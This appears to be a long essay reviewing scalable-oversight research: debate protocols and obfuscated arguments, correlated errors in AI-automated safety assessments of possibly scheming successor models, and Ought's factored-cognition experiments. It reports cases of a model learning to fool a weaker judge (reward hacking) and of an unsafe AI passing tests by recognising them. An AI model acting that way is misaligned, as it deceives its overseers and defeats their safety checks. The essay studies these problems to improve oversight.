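Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies find that it works, and 40 of 60 do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

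An argument whose q claims must all be true is more fragile. If one randomly chosen claim is false, each claim has only a 1/q chance of being the false one, but the conclusion always fails. So ρ equals q. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also give this value in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The puzzle in the previous section was to decide whether the number of Bs among twenty parts is even. Its ρ is 20, because changing any one part changes the answer.

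The table shows how the form of an argument affects the amount of work when the debaters split claims three times. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ³. A full check would cover q³ claims at the bottom level. Bob's cost grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, mainly because q subclaims have 2ᑫ possible combinations of answers.

| How the subclaims support each claim | q | ρ | ρ³ | q³ | 2³ᑫ |
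| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4 must be true | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| All 12 must be true | 12 | 12 | 1,728 | 1,728 | 69 billion |
| Most of 12 must be true, and 8 are | 12 | 4 | 64 | 1,728 | 69 billion |
| Most of 99 must be true, and 50 are | 99 | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 | about 10⁸⁹ |
| Any one of 12 is enough, and all are true | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1,728 | 69 billion |

When every subclaim must be true, ρ³ equals q³, so debate saves essentially no work compared with checking everything. Debate does save work when an argument has spare evidence, but such arguments tend to have many subclaims, which makes Bob's task enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that q stays small.

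### The error in the first version

The 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors on the revised paper. The old definition limited changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities (the chance of each answer given other answers), while the new one limits changes in their marginal probabilities (the chance of each answer by itself).

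The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose each of the 40 favourable studies has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more are wrong is about one in 50,000. Now suppose instead that, one time in five, some group of ten studies is wrong because all ten used the same faulty instrument. Each study still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the majority now disappears 20% of the time.

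In the second case the marginal probabilities have changed by only 5%, but some conditional probabilities have changed much more. Once nine studies have failed, for example, a tenth is certain to fail. A definition that allowed only small conditional changes would exclude this case and make the argument look much safer than it is. The new definition includes it, and its limit of 4 × 5% gives exactly the 20%.

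The corrected proof needs the marginal version because an honest Alice catches Bob by choosing the subclaim whose individual probability he got most wrong. Stability ensures that when Bob is badly wrong about a claim, he is also wrong enough about at least one of its subclaims for her to pursue the error.

### What an honest and a dishonest prover can earn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a two-part theorem. The first part, completeness, applies when Alice answers honestly, can solve every subclaim and has a stable split. She then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If four claims must all be true at each level (ρ = 4) and there are three splits (d = 3), this is 1/4⁴, or 1/256.

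The second part, soundness, covers any Alice, including one who uses obfuscated arguments. For each strategy she might use, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. In the example, an Alice who is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of at most 0.9/256 plus η. An honest Alice gets only slightly more, so η has to be tiny to preserve her advantage.

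By a rough calculation from the paper's theorem about training, η must be 1/12,800 to guarantee that Alice answers more than 90% of questions correctly in this example. The size of Bob's calculation is then about 24 trillion times the length of the question, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Alice must also have a stable split that she can solve on all but one in 12,800 questions. These are requirements for a worst-case proof, and a trained model might manage with much less. But they show that the effort the paper calls "comparable" for Bob can still be very large.

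The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build him. It constructs him using the true answers to the questions, and if developers had those, they would not need a debate. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, because the theorem lets him adapt to her strategy.

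The theorem also assumes that every subclaim has a correct answer and that the agreed rule turns the correct answers into the correct conclusion. Those assumptions cover much of what makes a problem separable. In the earlier transit authority example, a rule that approved the whole plan if each cut was sensible by itself would break the second assumption, so the guarantee would not apply. The theory is therefore about finding errors in arguments that somebody has already split properly, and it gives no evidence that a messy practical problem can be split that way.

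### Correct arguments that lose

Sometimes Alice knows the right answer but can defend it only with an unstable argument. She then loses under these rules, because the protocol cannot distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. A dishonest Alice still cannot win with an unstable argument. The stability requirement therefore limits how many questions debate can handle without weakening its guarantee against false answers.

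Alice needs only one stable argument, and she can sometimes find one by adding evidence. For example, she could support a code change with overlapping tests, so that her argument still holds if a few of the tests are flawed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that unstable arguments will mostly be mathematical, so that a computer can check them as formal proofs, while debate handles scientific evidence and other matters of degree. This would help a lot if arguments divided neatly into these two kinds, but I doubt that they always do. A program is secure only if every way into it is secure, and whether a particular weakness matters may depend on how its users behave. An argument that the program is secure is therefore fragile like a proof, but a computer cannot check all of it. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments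 that are either small enough or robust enough to check by random sampling.

### A simpler protocol with the same limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and is more likely to pick one that matters more to the conclusion.

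Suppose Alice says that 40 of 60 studies favour a drug, when there is no majority. At least ten of those 40 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. He needs to know how the studies support the conclusion, but nothing about drugs. If the argument is split three times, with a ρ of 4 each time, he catches a false answer at least one time in 64, and about 190 debates are enough to give him a 95% chance of catching it.

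This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Bob no longer has to give a probability for every combination of answers, so the protocol avoids the work that grows with 2³ᑫ.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. In the example with a ρ of 4, a checker needs at least 52 answers about the 64 or more claims at the bottom to be right at least 90% of the time, even if it can see the whole argument and an honest Bob helps. This is consistent with the 2018 result because there Bob could work out all the answers himself, and that work was not counted. Any further progress would have to come from something outside the model, such as knowledge of how the claims are related or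 of how people reach their judgements.

### Whether the 2026 experiments could have revealed obfuscation

Several groups tested debate with language models in 2026. Such an experiment can reveal obfuscation only if the honest side sometimes knows an answer is wrong but cannot find the error, and the researchers record when this happens.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. With an opponent, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level.

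These debates did not split any claims. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another wrote a critique of up to 150 words, and the judge read both in full. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer, so finding an error did not prove the answer wrong. Hidden errors may have caused some of the judge's mistakes, but the study did not separate those mistakes from ones with other causes.

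The word limit makes this harder to study. Without it, the critic learned to win with long, forceful text whether or not the solution was correct. But in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the limit may keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws, which are the kind an obfuscated argument would contain.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on programming, logic and mathematics without training them to debate. A critic's opening speech helped most judges, but further rebuttals added little. On programming problems, one pair of models scored 0.833 with rebuttals and 0.846 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Critics could often point to something definite, such as an input on which a program failed. This suggests that many errors were easy to locate, so the tasks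 were a poor test of obfuscation. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, but the study did not report whether the critic had suspected an error it could not find.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defend assigned statements for three rounds. Their instructions include criticising each other's reasoning but not splitting claims into smaller ones, so this format does not test recursive debate either.

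Only Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used small models, with one to eight billion parameters, and trained them on questions about long reading passages. Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%.

Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, and I agree. Their debates were too shallow to conceal errors, they had no measure of obfuscation, and they chose questions they believed any competent reader could answer. The results do suggest that small models have trouble with the basic skills the protocol needs, such as splitting a claim sensibly and judging how likely each part is to be true.

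Guan and Hou recommend future tests with deep arguments, deliberately hidden flaws and claims that are much harder to check than to make. Before each debate, researchers could also ask the honest debater whether the opponent's conclusion is wrong and, if so, where the error is. If honest debaters won when they could locate the error and lost when they could not, obfuscation would be the likely cause of the losses.

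## Combining correct pieces whose errors are shared

Debate theory takes the rule for combining subclaims as given. When the subclaims come from scientific studies, researchers have to work out the rule themselves, and it depends on how likely the studies are to be wrong together. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers could get this step catastrophically wrong even if every study were sound.

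They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI is not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe, or one person's judgement of all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new AI, which then helps to assess its own successor. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but a mistake in this assessment might be discovered only once a dangerous AI was in use.

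### Ten studies and one assumption

Ten papers that share a blind spot can all miss a scheming AI, as in the earlier example. To see how much this weakens the evidence, suppose an AI passes ten safety studies. A safe AI always passes, while an unsafe one passes any given study one time in three. Each pass therefore favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If the studies' errors are independent, the evidence combines like this:

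1. A safe AI passes all ten with probability 1.
2. An unsafe AI passes all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.
3. The ten passes favour "safe" by 59,049 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should now think there is about a 0.002% chance that the AI is unsafe.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the AI cannot recognise a test. This assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and if it is, an unsafe AI behaves well in all ten.

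1. With probability 0.8 the assumption is true, and an unsafe AI passes all ten one time in 59,049. This contributes 0.8 ÷ 59,049, or about 0.00001.
2. With probability 0.2 the assumption is false, and an unsafe AI is certain to pass. This contributes 0.2.
3. An unsafe AI therefore passes all ten with probability 0.20001.
4. The evidence favours "safe" by 1 ÷ 0.20001, or about 5 to 1.
5. From even odds, the chance that the AI is unsafe is 0.20001 ÷ 1.20001, or about 17%.

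The chance of an unsafe AI is almost 10,000 times higher than in the first calculation. Bowkis and colleagues call the problem correlated uncertainty.

Multiplying the results can cause this mistake even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose the 3 to 1 already allows for the doubtful assumption. An unsafe AI must then pass one study in six when the assumption is true, because 0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 = 1/3. The ten studies together still give 5 to 1.

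The 20% is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Odds in favour of "safe" after ten passes | Chance that the AI is unsafe, from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 983 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 17% |

People are prone to this error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies in which people treated linked sources as independent. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong thought *Automated alignment is harder than you think* overemphasized overconfidence. The commenter argued that people know AI-generated research is less trustworthy and will give it less weight, so the main harm will be lost productivity.

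Such caution would help, but a flat discount on each study doesn't fix the total. If a reader counts each study as 2 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, ten studies still give 1,024 to 1. Counting each as 1.175 to 1 happens to give the correct 5 to 1 for ten studies, but it gives 25 to 1 for twenty, when the odds should still be 5 to 1.

### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error. AI agents may share weights, training data or a reward model whose biases they have all learned. Human reviewers may share blind spots. The studies may share a method, or a theory of how AI agents behave. An AI reviewer may not help much if it resembles the AI that did the work. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that a model more readily accepts a wrong answer if it was likely to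 make the same mistake itself.

Some links between studies are easy to find, such as a shared technique. Others do not show up even when every pair is compared. Suppose four possibilities are equally likely: only study A is wrong, only B is wrong, only C is wrong, or all three are wrong. Each study is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, exactly as if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence would predict.

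Errors can also become linked suddenly. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes wrong at once. Another commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this with the models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were linked using data from a period when house prices only rose.

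### Two objections to existing schemes

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that one person can judge every piece of safety research correctly, which existing schemes assume. One piece might be judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different, newer AI. Experts could disagree about that no matter how finely someone splits the rest of the problem.

Their other objection is that the judgements are linked probabilities, which no existing scheme recombines satisfactorily. This is slightly overstated for debate, since some protocols let debaters give conditional answers or a probability for each combination of answers. But in these protocols, debaters can express only the links they already know about.

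Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole, and they leave open how often this is true of alignment research. The concession seems right, but it only deals with the objection about judgement. That objection doesn't arise in the ten-study example, because every piece is easy and every verdict on a piece is correct.

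Anthropic replied to the worry about judgement in a 2026 post on its own automated researchers. These researchers work on one alignment failure at a time, and their fixes are tested on a benchmark instead of being judged by fallible people. This makes each result easier to trust, but the results aren't independent, because twenty fixes that pass the same benchmark have all gone untested for whatever it doesn't measure.

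### Mapping the links

One proposed remedy comes from engineers who write safety cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for the idea of mapping links with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects and a table of probabilities for each item.

For the ten studies, the diagram would have two causes: whether the AI is safe and whether the shared assumption is true. Arrows would run from both causes to each of the ten results. This takes 42 numbers, one for each cause and four for each result. Without the diagram, covering every combination of the twelve items would take 4,095 numbers.

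*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows why links matter in a real argument, although it uses simpler arithmetic than a Bayesian network. Its hypothetical safety case claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI offline within seven days. To do so, the developer must detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down, each by a deadline. The paper assigns these steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%.

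Multiplying them gives 43%, before allowing for any doubt about how the steps fit together. But the same team and budget might be behind all three steps, so the steps may well fail together. The true figure is 60% if the failures overlap as much as possible and 30% if they never overlap. Shared failures help when every step has to succeed, because the failures fall on the same occasions, but they do harm in the ten-study example, where a single failed study would have exposed the unsafe AI.

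The numbers are hard to supply. In the type of network described in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), a user must specify how the supporting claims at each step combine, how much each one matters, and how much doubt remains that none of them explains. The last figure can cover unknown problems with one step, but a doubt that affects several steps must be shown separately in the diagram.

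Modellers sometimes leave such links out even when they know about them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses a Bayesian model to estimate the probability of consciousness, treats the model's indicators as independent once the feature they point to is known. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is unrealistic and could lead to counting the same evidence twice.

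Practitioners are also sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of the practice and only one, who had used Bayesian networks, had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the figures from their own method to compare arguments, because the absolute values mean little.

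The biggest limit is that nobody can draw a link they don't know about, and the studies may not reveal it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that reports alone cannot, in general, show whether they come from one source or several, because either could produce the same set of reports. Bara also tested a program that groups reports by similarity. Changing how the reports were written altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources altered it by only 0.04.

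### Fewer studies, or different ones

A handful of studies has fewer links to get wrong than a thousand studies do. But if an AI chooses the handful, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could instead carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would then predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and more accurate predictions would earn a better score.

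This would give people much less to read. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if all of that research depends on a false assumption, new studies that share the assumption would score well.

Looking for studies that could fail for different reasons seems more promising. In the ten-study example, another thousand studies with the same assumption would leave the odds at 5 to 1. One more 3-to-1 study that did not need the assumption would raise them to 15 to 1. A direct, 90%-accurate test of the assumption would raise them to 37 to 1 if the assumption passed.

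Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to safety techniques. They compared seven techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the existing techniques all fail together 10% of the time. Adding one that fails in the same cases leaves that risk unchanged, while adding an independent one that fails half the time cuts the risk of them all failing together to 5%.

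### Testing the argument

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* presents an argument without experiments. The arithmetic is certain, but how much of the doubt in real safety studies is shared is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight schemes on questions whose answers are linked and already known to researchers. These could be sets of related events to predict, problems that an expert can mark but a novice cannot, or research finished after a model's training data ends. Such tests would show whether a scheme can handle identified links, but success might not carry over to real safety assessments, where some links are unknown and nobody has the answers.

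No one seems to have directly tested yet whether linked errors mislead people who assess a body of AI-written safety research. But several 2026 experiments bear on parts of the argument.

Part of the argument is that AI systems make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question.

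The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated result. A more varied panel may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

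Kohli's figures also suggest that people's errors are less closely linked than the models', as Bowkis and colleagues expected. But the correct answer to each question was the one most of 100 people chose, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. The comparison therefore cannot show whether human reviewers share fewer blind spots.

Other experiments tested whether models can combine linked evidence when they have the facts. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how often reports from the same source were wrong together. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, but only one when their errors were fully shared.

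Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers when the prompt gave the exact figures. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they matched it in 319 and 435 of 998 cases respectively, although the description didn't contain enough information to work out the exact answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three completely dependent reports as almost three independent ones even when it had the figures.

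Most of Haiku's error in that case went away when it was told to count each source only once. But the same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports were at least partly independent, because it led them to discard real evidence.

A model can also recognize a link and not use it. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 several papers about medical trials, such as two papers from one trial of a migraine drug and a third from a separate trial. For all three treatments in the original test, it picked out the separate trial ten times out of ten. But when asked in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five.

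For each of two further treatments, telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. Five treatments is a small sample, and results for other models were mixed. The remedy also relied on labels showing which trial each paper came from. Medical trials have registration numbers for this purpose, but alignment papers have no similar label to show that two of them depend on the same unstated assumption.

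## Experiments in which people saw only one piece of a problem

The proofs and calculations so far assume that people can do their part when they see only one piece of a problem. The research organisation Ought ran trials between 2018 and 2020 to test this. Researchers who study crowd work, in which many people do small paid tasks online, had already spent years splitting up jobs such as sorting lists and summarising stories.

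### Programming in ten-minute turns

In the autumn of 2018, Ought had people write programs in relay. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen them before. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone.

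In total, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, which by Ought's estimate would have been enough for one person to solve many of them.

The longest chain had 41 players and took almost seven hours. It failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. The puzzle was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a true-or-false flag for each digit, and the faulty line set the flag for a number's first digit to false. The line looks correct until the reader knows what the flags are for and what the puzzle requires. Another player later said that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was rarely enough for both.

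The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A prime test is separable because it works or fails regardless of what the rest of the program does. The 41 players could have used a similar check by running the program on ten-digit numbers and seeing whether the answer was 1, since only one ten-digit number, 9,876,543,210, fits their puzzle.

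The relay is weak evidence against splitting tasks. Ought reported in December 2018 that some players could not have solved these puzzles alone either, and that players needed several turns to learn to leave their work in good order for the next person. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles had fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. Most importantly, there was no comparison group of people working alone on the same puzzles. The relay also limited people's time but not what they could look at, so a fast reader could still see the whole problem.

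### From doing the work to checking it

Ought had people split problems among themselves in seven one-hour sessions, with seven to ten participants each. In most sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one question in a tree of subquestions, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass further subquestions on to others. An SAT question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice.

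In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, partly because of the size of the trees. For example, participants would decide which of two lists of the nouns in a sentence was better, instead of listing the nouns themselves.

In a game that Ought used and described in *What we do and why* (2019), two experts read a review of a music album and gave rival answers to a question about it. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, who had to choose between the answers. Neither expert could misquote the review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, and so never saw the whole review, but could ask up to six questions. Each question got two rival answers, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way.

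Ought could not show that this approach worked reliably. Participants struggled to find good questions, and the ones they found often suited only album reviews. Work on one tree of questions ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 turns by 22 people, without producing a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as in recursive debate.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

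For the next experiment, Ought prepared the arguments in advance. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, by supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert tried to undermine every step, using only other quotations.

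Each judge saw only one step of an argument, without the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

Saunders and colleagues tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone. At depth 1, they saw it with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they saw the full tree, with subclaims between the claim and the quotations. The main analysis covers 49 trees (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones) and 2,722 judgements.

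In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. Saunders and colleagues cared most about precision, because they considered accepting a false claim the worse error. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra claims.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
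| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (with quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (with subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Saunders and colleagues chose the pass mark after seeing the data. They chose whose judgement of a step counted, from the most sceptical judge to the most generous, and how high that judgement had to be. For each depth separately, they picked the settings that gave the highest recall with a precision above 80%.

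In the depth 0 row, for example, judges who saw no evidence had perfect precision because the chosen settings accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. Two claims picked at random would both be true about a quarter of the time.

The result for depth 2 is harder to attribute to luck. Random guessing would have produced a split as good as 10 to 1 less than one time in 500 if the settings had been fixed in advance, but they were not, and other reasonable settings did much worse. When the middle judgement of each step had to reach 75%, accuracy was 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The trial therefore suggests that people can catch some bad arguments one step at a time, but it doesn't show how well. It also doesn't show that subclaims helped, since depth 2 was barely better than depth 1.

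### How noisy judges sink good arguments

Under the settings chosen for depth 2, a step failed if any judge rated it below about 23%, which in effect gave every judge a veto. The average tree had 32 judgements. If each judge had a 3% chance of giving a sound step an unfairly low rating, 62% of sound arguments would fail. In the experiment, 58% of the true claims failed, so noise alone could explain the low recall, even if every piece were perfectly separable.

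Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Saunders and colleagues hoped to improve performance with deeper trees, but under the weakest-step rule, these need much more reliable judgements. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree of depth 5 has 121 steps. If judges had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each step, 70% of sound arguments would fail.

### A quotation that means something else in context

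To study the errors, Saunders and colleagues used a more moderate pass mark. They counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. (Their summary figures for the same settings imply eight false claims.)

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two real quotations from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". But the reviewer was describing immature adults in their twenties, which is clear from other remarks in the review, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

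In the general pattern Saunders and colleagues describe, a claim looks more than 60% likely from a quotation and less than 10% likely from the whole review. A rebuttal had room for about 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000. Suppose the quotations make it 60% likely that the activists are at school, and the review contains four separate hints that they are adults, each twice as likely to appear if they are adults as if they are at school. One hint lowers the chance that they are at school to 43%, two lower it to 27%, three to 16% and all four to 9%. If the rebuttal has room for only two hints, a judge who reasons perfectly will still give the false claim a 27% chance, which is above the 23% pass mark that gave the best results at depth 2.

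A better format might fix this, but more careful judges would not. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the second expert make claims as well as quote. The expert could then claim that the activists have all left school and support that claim in a separate branch, where other judges would check the hints. The judge of the main claim would see one short sentence stating everything the hints implied. The same loss of context affects automated fact-checkers that split a text into single claims.

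Some true claims also failed because the evidence for them was scattered. One review describes a woman who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but the reviewer doesn't say so in any one sentence. An expert who claims that the reviewer liked the film therefore has no short quote to support the claim.

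### Evidence that was never there

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims identified the politics as the reason for the excitement, but judges overlooked this gap.

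Unlike in the activists case, the judges here had everything they needed to notice the problem. The second expert could have pointed it out in one sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing.

The next table sorts the causes Saunders and colleagues recorded. Many trees had more than one cause. The last column is an interpretation of their descriptions.

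| Recorded cause | False claims that passed | True claims that failed | Main source of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges missed an absence of evidence | 8 | – | Untrained judges, rebuttals limited to quotations |
| Single steps were too complex | 8 | – | Small trees |
| Evidence was ambiguous, figurative or indirect | 3 | 6 | Entanglement, small trees |
| Main claim was not clearly true or false | 3 | 5 | Poor claims |
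| Expert built the argument badly | – | 8 | Poor arguments |
| Second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 | – | Poor rebuttals |

Nine errors involved evidence that was hard to judge in small pieces, the table's closest category to entanglement. Eight of the nine also had another recorded fault, such as an unclear main claim or a badly chosen rebuttal. The activists example shows that entanglement can cause a careful judge to fail, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens.

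The experiment also used an unusual set of claims. Ought employees who knew its purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, which gave them more context than intended. Ought then turned to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant. These small trials are preliminary evidence even about people, and people dispute what they imply for AI.

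### Rating scenes without the rest of the story

Crowd-work researchers have run clearer tests of the effects of missing context, because they could compare people who saw a fragment with people who saw everything. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) asked online workers to rate the importance of scenes in a 4,193-word mystery story and a 104-minute film.

The story shows why this is hard to do in pieces. Two police officers, Bennis and Figueroa, touch the same man in a burning flat. Bennis says the man felt warm and Figueroa says he felt cold, so their superiors suspect that Figueroa left a living man to die. The man was already dead, and the officers disagreed because Bennis's hand was cold and Figueroa's was hot. Earlier, outside the building, Bennis had patted snow on another man whose clothes were on fire, while Figueroa had been feeling her way along a hot wall. Someone who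 reads only the scene in the snow sees a rescue and cannot know that it explains why the dead man felt warm to Bennis.

Verroios and Bernstein compared four groups of people who rated the importance of scenes in a story or film. The first group rated four consecutive scenes without seeing any others. The second read the whole story or watched the whole film. The third used a context tree, in which workers summarised a few scenes each, other workers summarised those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the whole. New workers then rated the importance of each part, starting at the top, with the relevant summaries in front of them. The fourth group saw only the top summary and the scenes they had to rate. Ratings from experienced freelancers who had seen everything served as the standard.

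Workers who saw only fragments did worst. For the film, context trees did 200% to 300% better than these workers at picking fewer than nine important scenes, and came close to the results of people who had watched the whole film. For the story, context trees did about 50% better on average when picking fewer than twelve.

Having eight isolated workers rate each scene of the film instead of two did not bring their ranking closer to the freelancers'. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but the workers all lacked the same information.

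A summary from the top of the tree was enough for the story, because it included almost every important event. The top summary for the film left out too much, so workers also needed the more detailed summaries lower down. A supervisor who wants to give every judge the same one-page briefing would have to know in advance which details will matter.

Context trees also cost more than paying a few workers to read the whole story ($70 versus $40) or watch the whole film ($210 versus $80). At these lengths, splitting the work was worse value. It would make sense only for material too long for any one person, and Verroios and Bernstein did not test summaries of anything that long.

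### Clues that look irrelevant apart

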